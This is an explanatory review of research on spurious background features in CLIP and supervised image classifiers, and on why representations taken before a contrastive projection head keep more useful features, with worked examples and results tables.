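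They also trained supervised classifiers on these mixtures. More styles made both methods more robust, and CLIP was consistently ahead. This result differs from Fang and colleagues' experiment on ImageNet photographs, where captions made almost no difference, and suggests that the training method adds robustness beyond what the images provide. Rich captions probably don't explain CLIP's lead, since the added images had only template captions such as "an image of a dog".

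### Animals on unusual backgrounds

In the same paper as ColoredCOCO, Wang and colleagues introduced CounterAnimal, a test set aimed at the spurious features that CLIP itself has learned. They collected animal photographs from iNaturalist, a site where people share wildlife sightings, discarded the poor ones and labelled the backgrounds by hand. Then they ran a CLIP model on the photographs and kept the classes whose accuracy changed by more than 5% with the background. For each class, the photographs with the highest-accuracy background formed the easy group, and those with the lowest-accuracy background formed the hard group. CounterAnimal covers 45 classes, with 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs. The CLIP model used for this selection recognized 97.6% of polar bears on snow and 70.9% on grass.

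Other models also did worse on the hard photographs. In the table, ViT is a type of image encoder, and L is larger than B:

| Model and training data | Easy | Hard | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32, LAION-400M (used for selection) | 67.1% | 37.0% | 30.2 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16, OpenAI's data | 73.1% | 56.6% | 16.5 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, OpenAI's data | 85.4% | 70.3% | 15.1 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, DataComp (filtered web data) | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 |
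| Supervised VGG-11, ImageNet | 73.4% | 56.1% | 17.3 |
| Supervised ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 85.0% | 75.0% | 10.0 |
| Supervised ConvNext-L, ImageNet | 89.1% | 81.5% | 7.7 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that ImageNet models are more robust to these backgrounds than CLIP. Among models with similar accuracy on the easy photographs, the ImageNet models lead by almost five points at 85% accuracy and by less than two at 89%. At 73%, OpenAI's model is level with VGG-11. Larger CLIP models and carefully filtered data reduced the drop in accuracy, but more data alone did not reliably do so.

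Wang and colleagues deliberately chose the photographs based on one CLIP model's failures, which inflates that model's drop. ImageNet-A has the opposite bias, toward the failures of a supervised model. CLIP models with the same architecture but other training data still lose 22 to 24 points, compared with 30 for the model used in the selection, so the weakness isn't peculiar to one model.

CounterAnimal shows that CLIP relies on spurious features of its own, but not that it relies on them more than supervised models do. CLIP models trained on similar web data probably share many weaknesses with the model used to select the dataset's backgrounds, and nobody searched for backgrounds that mislead ImageNet models.

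The backgrounds cause only part of the drop. In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) cut the animals out, placed them on plain gray and enlarged them. For a CLIP ViT-L/14 model, the gap between the easy and hard photographs shrank from 15.0 to 8.5 points, so more than half of it remained without any background. They had used the correct label to pick out the animal among the objects in each picture, but a method that didn't use the label left almost the same gap, 8.8 points. The background's share may be smaller than the 6.5 points that disappeared, because enlarging the animals also evens out differences in size.

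In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) gave a lower estimate. They blocked parts of each image inside the model to see which parts supported its answer, and counted an error as background-driven if those parts lay mostly in the background. By this measure, the background accounted for 6.2% of the errors on easy photographs and 7.3% on hard ones. Most of the other errors came from the model confusing similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah. The overall error rate rose from 32.1% on easy photographs to 46.6% on hard ones. Background-driven errors were a small part of that increase, rising from about 2% of all photographs to 3.4%.

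That count probably misses some cases. In Xue and colleagues' theory, the score is a weighted sum, so a misleading background can change which of two similar animals scores higher even when most of the evidence comes from the animal. Removing the background, as Rubinstein and colleagues did, would reveal such a case.

CLIP is still sensitive to backgrounds. Agarwal and colleagues also used an image editor to place objects from 33 ImageNet classes on 20 backgrounds each, and CLIP's accuracy fell by an average of 23.8 points. Some classes were hardly affected, while others lost more than 50 points. When the objects were also shrunk, the accuracy of OpenAI's ViT-B/16 model fell from 52.2% to 25.0%, and the share of its errors driven by the background rose from 15.6% to 33.9%. This fits the calculation in which accuracy falls as the background becomes stronger relative to the animal. But all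 18 models tested were CLIP-type, so the test doesn't compare CLIP with supervised learning.

### Prompts or trained classifiers

The theory's argument that prompts are more robust than a classifier trained on labels has clearer support. In *From What to How*, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) compared text prompts with label-trained linear classifiers on the same image encoders. They measured how well each method separated true members of a class from distractors, images that contained something misleading. With spurious visual cues, the prompts did better. Some of those cues came from a list of known artifacts in ImageNet, which may have put the label-trained classifiers at a disadvantage.

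Such classifiers can be dangerous in medicine. Dreyer and colleagues trained one to detect melanoma, using the representations of a CLIP model for skin images, and found that it treated a reddish tint as a sign of harmless skin. When they added red to the test images, accuracy on melanomas fell from 80.5% to 59.9%, while accuracy on the other images rose from 68.1% to 82.8%.

Prompts did much worse than trained classifiers when a word was ambiguous, such as "crane" for a bird or a machine, and when writing appeared in the image. More detailed prompts helped, especially when the image contained writing. The theory excludes these errors because it represents each prompt as the exact average of its class, while a real prompt has to convey the class in words.

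## The March 2024 analysis of projection heads

A classifier trained on labels often does better using an earlier layer of an image encoder than using the encoder's final output. Xue, Gan and colleagues (2024) studied why in *Investigating the Benefits of Projection Head for Representation Learning*. Joshi and Mirzasoleiman also worked on the paper, which covers models trained on images alone, by contrastive or supervised learning, rather than CLIP.

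SimCLR, the contrastive method that pairs two altered copies of a picture, puts a small network called a projection head on top of the image encoder. Training applies the loss to the head's output, but the user then discards the head and trains a classifier on the encoder's output. *Radial Basis Function Networks as Projection Heads in Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) describes the same pattern in five standard training methods.

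Discarding the projection head is odd because the loss never acts directly on the layer that people keep. Yet it can improve accuracy substantially. In *The Geometry of Projection Heads*, Chaudhry (2026) trained SimCLR on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. A linear classifier scored 52.3% using the encoder's output and 37.6% using the head's.

Contrastive training teaches a model to ignore whatever differs between the two copies of a picture. If the copies differ in color, the model learns to ignore color, which hurts if it later has to tell cat breeds apart by their coats. Chaudhry argues that with a projection head, the encoder can keep the color information while the head removes it.

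### The linear model

Xue and colleagues start with images made of independent features, where feature i equals +φᵢ or −φᵢ. Augmentation randomly alters each image to produce two copies. It replaces the sign of feature i with a random one with probability αᵢ, and also adds noise of variance σ². The encoder and the projection head are linear, with weight matrices W₁ and W₂.

According to Theorem 3.3, the loss-minimizing solution with the smallest weights satisfies W₁W₁ᵀ = W₂ᵀW₂. The two layers then have the same singular values, so they stretch features by the same factors. For example, the layers could multiply a feature by 4 using factors of 4 and 1 or factors of 2 and 2, but the even split needs smaller weights overall. Theorem 3.4, from earlier work, shows that gradient descent with very small steps preserves the equality if the starting weights satisfy it.

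The whole network therefore squares the encoder's feature weights. Theorem 3.5 gives the values for the features that the model keeps, whose number can't exceed the number of output dimensions:

weight after the head = (1 − αᵢ)φᵢ / (φᵢ² + σ²)

weight before the head = the square root of the weight after it

Take two features of strength 1, shape and color, and no noise. Augmentation leaves shape alone and randomizes the sign of color 75% of the time. After the head, the weights are 1 and 0.25, a ratio of 4 to 1. Before the head they are 1 and 0.5, or 2 to 1. (The proof in the appendix has 1 − 2α instead of 1 − α, which would be right if augmentation flipped the sign instead of randomizing it.)

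Suppose a later task depends only on color. The head's output still contains all the information, because a linear classifier can simply multiply color by four. But learning to do that takes more labelled examples. A standard bound on the number needed grows with

r = (sum of the squared feature values) / (square of the useful feature's value)

where each value includes its weight. After the head, r is (1 + 0.0625)/0.0625 = 17, and before it (1 + 0.25)/0.25 = 5. If the task depends on shape, the head's output is slightly better, at 1.06 against 1.25.

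The encoder's output is preferable when training has given the useful feature too little weight. Corollary 3.7 describes three such cases: augmentation disrupts the useful feature more than the other features the model keeps, the useful feature is too weak in the training images, or it is too strong. A strong feature can get too little weight because the loss favors outputs of a certain size, which a strong feature reaches with only a small weight. With noise of variance 1 and equal disruption, features of strength 1 and 4 get weights of 0.5 and 0.24 after the head.

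In deeper linear networks, the weights given to different features diverge gradually from layer to layer. If the final ratio between two features' weights in a 12-layer network is 4 to 1, it is 2 to 1 after six layers and 1.4 to 1 after three. The best layer for a task can be in the middle of the network. In the researchers' simulation, it moved closer to the input as the network gave the useful feature less weight.

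### Features that survive only before the head

A linear head with these weights can weaken a feature that the encoder has learned but can't remove it. Theorem 3.8 shows that a non-linear head can remove such a feature. In the theorem's model, each layer multiplies a feature by a weight and reduces the size of the result by a learned threshold, giving zero if the result is no larger than the threshold. Augmentation now preserves shape perfectly and randomizes color every time, so color in the head's output only increases the loss.

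Suppose the head starts with a weight of 0.2 on color and a threshold of 0.04. It blocks color once the encoder's output for color falls to 0.04/0.2 = 0.2. Training also lowers the weight and raises the threshold, so the blocking happens at 0.2 or above. After that, color has no effect on the loss, so training stops changing the encoder's output for it. The encoder still represents color even though the head's output contains none. The theorem requires starting weights in a suitable range, as in this example.

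Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks all weights slightly at each training step, works against this. It keeps shrinking the encoder's weight on color after the loss stops affecting it. Xue and colleagues argue that typical values are too small to matter, and estimate that a decay of 10⁻⁶ would remove about 0.01% of the weight over 100 passes through the data. They apply the decay once per pass instead of at every step, but their conclusion holds for a value that small.

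### Class collapse

Training with class labels can make a model lose details, much as augmentation does. Supervised contrastive learning, or SupCon, treats all images of a class as matches for each other, not just two copies of the same image. This can lead to class collapse, in which a model trained to tell dogs from cats no longer separates fluffy dogs from other dogs.

A year earlier, in *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?*, the group (Xue, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) had proved that some models that minimize the SupCon loss can still distinguish subclasses in new images, but that the one with the smallest weights cannot. They also trained a network on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes in 20 groups, using only the group labels. Its accuracy on the 100 classes, which are the subclasses here, rose for about 200 epochs (passes through the data) and then fell.

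Ordinary contrastive learning has a different weakness, called feature suppression. If the representation has too few dimensions, the solution with the smallest weights keeps the features that best tell images apart, even when the class depends on other features. In a version of CIFAR-10 with irrelevant random bits added to each image, widening the network from 4 to 128 units raised accuracy on the finer classes from 34.4% to 76.7%.

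Combining the two losses can prevent both problems. On CIFAR-100, doing so raised accuracy on the 100 classes from 26.1% to 41.4%. *A Theoretical Framework for Preventing Class Collapse in Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) later showed how to choose the loss settings to preserve variation within classes.

Theorem 4.2 of the 2024 paper suggests another remedy. In the non-linear model, a feature that marks the subclass is present in the representation before the projection head but absent after it, under both SupCon and ordinary supervised training.

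### Experiments with real images

Xue and colleagues pasted handwritten digits onto CIFAR-10 photographs so they could control how much augmentation disrupts a useful feature. They trained SimCLR on the combined images, sometimes deleting the digit from one of the two copies of an image, and then tested how well the model recognized digits. Recognition was more accurate from the encoder's output than from the projection head's, and deleting digits more often widened this gap. Making the digits more visible hardly changed accuracy before the head, but accuracy after the head rose and then fell. Heavy weight decay narrowed the gap and could reverse it. These results match all three cases of Corollary 3.7 and the prediction about weight decay.

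For CIFAR-100, they trained networks on the 20 group labels and then trained linear classifiers for both the groups and the 100 classes:

| Training and test | Before the head | After the head |
|---|---|---|
| SupCon, 20 groups | 55.2% | 53.6% |
| SupCon, 100 classes | 36.0% | 25.7% |
| Supervised, 20 groups | 53.1% | 53.2% |
| Supervised, 100 classes | 33.7% | 29.7% |

The encoder's advantage is large only for the distinctions that the training labels left out, as the theory predicts. It is also smaller for supervised training, and weight decay may be part of the reason. The supervised networks used a weight decay of 5 × 10⁻⁴, 500 times the SupCon value. At a constant learning rate of 0.1, this decay would shrink a weight that the loss no longer affects to about 2% of its size over the roughly 78,000 training steps.

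Two more experiments concerned distribution shift. One used UrbanCars, a set of pictures of city and country cars, each with a background and a second object. Both match the type of car in 90.25% of the training images, and both conflict with it in 0.25%. The researchers adapted the supervised model to the conflicting images by training a new linear layer on 2 to 128 of them. Average accuracy was 82.2% for a network trained without a projection head and 86.1% for the encoder of a network trained with one.

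They also fine-tuned an ImageNet network with an added head, then trained linear classifiers on images with randomly swapped backgrounds. For a given accuracy on ordinary images, the encoder's output gave better accuracy on shifted images than the head's output. It also outperformed the original network and one fine-tuned without a head. But one of the four shifted test sets had the same kind of swapped backgrounds as the classifiers' training images, so it measured something closer to ordinary accuracy.

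### A head that doesn't learn

If unequal weighting explains the benefit, a head that only weights features unequally should work as well. Xue and colleagues tried one that leaves the first number in the representation alone, divides the second by a constant κ, the third by κ² and so on. Nothing in this head changes during training. They discarded it afterwards, just like an ordinary head:

| Test | No head | Trained head | Fixed head |
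|---|---|---|---|
| Digits on CIFAR-10, SimCLR | 77.0% | 97.3% | 97.3% |
| CIFAR-100, 100 classes, SupCon | 21.8% | 36.0% | 30.2% |
| CIFAR-100, 100 classes, supervised | 31.4% | 33.7% | 32.2% |
| UrbanCars, supervised | 82.2% | 86.1% | 87.0% |

Mirzasoleiman and colleagues conclude that reweighting accounts for all or most of the improvement. This fits the results on the digits and UrbanCars, but on CIFAR-100 the fixed head achieved about 60% of the trained head's gain with SupCon and a third with supervised training. CIFAR-100 is the test of class collapse, where the theory relies on a non-linear head to block features, so a trained head might well do something that fixed weights can't fully reproduce. They also set κ separately for each experiment, at values from 1.01 to 1.5.

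*An Empirical Study on Improving SimCLR's Nonlinear Projection Head* (2024) describes an earlier method, DirectCLR, whose fixed head keeps only some of the dimensions. In *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025) used a fixed head to confine neural collapse to the last layers, and an extra loss term to keep the encoder's representations spread out. They found that layers of one network with more collapse tended to transfer worse to new datasets (a correlation of −0.60).

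### Other explanations

The head might help simply by being narrow. *Neural Collapse by Design* (2026) reports that removing it from supervised contrastive training lowered accuracy by more than two points on every dataset tested except CIFAR-10. The paper suggests that the head helps by compressing 2,048 dimensions into 128. Xue and colleagues' fixed head can't rule this out, because it is also narrow in effect. With κ = 1.5, the value for SupCon on CIFAR-100, the twentieth dimension is weighted about 2,000 times less than the first.

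Chaudhry's experiment is more informative on this point because the head's output had 2,048 dimensions and the encoder's only 512. The head still reduced the spread among rotated copies of an image by a factor of about 22, and classification accuracy fell by 14.7 points. A head therefore doesn't need to be narrow to discard useful information, although narrowness may help in other ways.

When the same experiment used a small non-linear network as the classifier, accuracy was 55.5% before the head and 43.6% after it. The network improved on a linear classifier more after the head than before it, which Chaudhry takes as a sign that the head tangles information instead of simply erasing it. But most of the linear classifier's loss remained (11.9 of 14.7 points), which is closer to Xue and colleagues' view that features vanish after the head.

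Ouyang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Projection Head is Secretly an Information Bottleneck*, argue that a good head passes on what the contrastive task needs and filters out the rest. Heads modified on this principle improved accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100, a smaller version of ImageNet. They also prove a lower bound on how much information the encoder's output contains about the class. That bound can't exceed the information the contrastive task contains about the class, so it guarantees nothing for a feature that augmentation destroys, which is the case the earlier theory covers.

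### Labels and the connection to CLIP

An appendix to the 2023 paper on CLIP links the two lines of work. There, Xue and colleagues applied SupCon to their example of cows on grass and proved that it entangles the core and spurious features. Every image ends up as a single number,

core + (2p − 1) × spurious

where p is how often the grass and the cow go together in training. No classifier on top can then respond to the cow without also responding to the grass. When p is close to 1 and the core feature has variance 1, accuracy is about 50% on conflict examples and 74% on all shifted test images. The printed theorem says nearly 0% and at most 50%, because its last step treats a probability of one half as zero. With the correction, SupCon falls between CLIP-style training (69% and 81%) and the limits for supervised learning (33% and 67%).

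The entanglement is clearer in the model with many classes. If the spurious feature is ten times as strong as the core feature, the two classes of a pair appear on a line at these positions:

| | Spurious feature negative | Spurious feature positive |
|---|---|---|
| Class −1 | −101 | 99 |
| Class +1 | −99 | 101 |

A single cut through the line can put at most three of these four groups on the correct side, so no linear classifier can exceed 75% accuracy. A linear classifier trained on the original data gets 50%.

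Yet when Xue and colleagues added SupCon and SimCLR to their comparison on Conceptual Captions, both were only about as robust as plain supervised learning. This isn't a good test of the entanglement theorem, because the theorem describes the layer that the SupCon loss acts on. They discarded the projection head and trained a linear classifier on the layer before it, where more features survive according to the 2024 theory.

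They think SimCLR learns features much as CLIP does but loses robustness at the final step, because without text prompts it needs a classifier trained on labels. In *TRACER*, Asadollahzadeh, Liu and colleagues (2026) also note that fine-tuning CLIP often reduces its robustness.

This makes the two theories hard to combine. Prompts work with CLIP's final layer because training aligned that layer with text. Using a layer before the head instead requires training a classifier on labels, as with SimCLR. The encoder's extra features are therefore most useful to someone who has labelled images without the old spurious correlation, as in the UrbanCars experiment.

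Labels from the original data may sometimes be enough. Uselis and Oh (2025), in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization*, trained classifiers on different layers of existing networks. Even with only the original training labels, earlier layers improved accuracy under shift by 7% on colored digits and 20% on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, though they used some shifted images to choose the layer. When they trained the classifiers on many shifted images instead, the best earlier layer beat the last one by 1.6 to 16.8 points in ResNets. In vision transformers, the difference ranged from −0.2 to 1.3 points.
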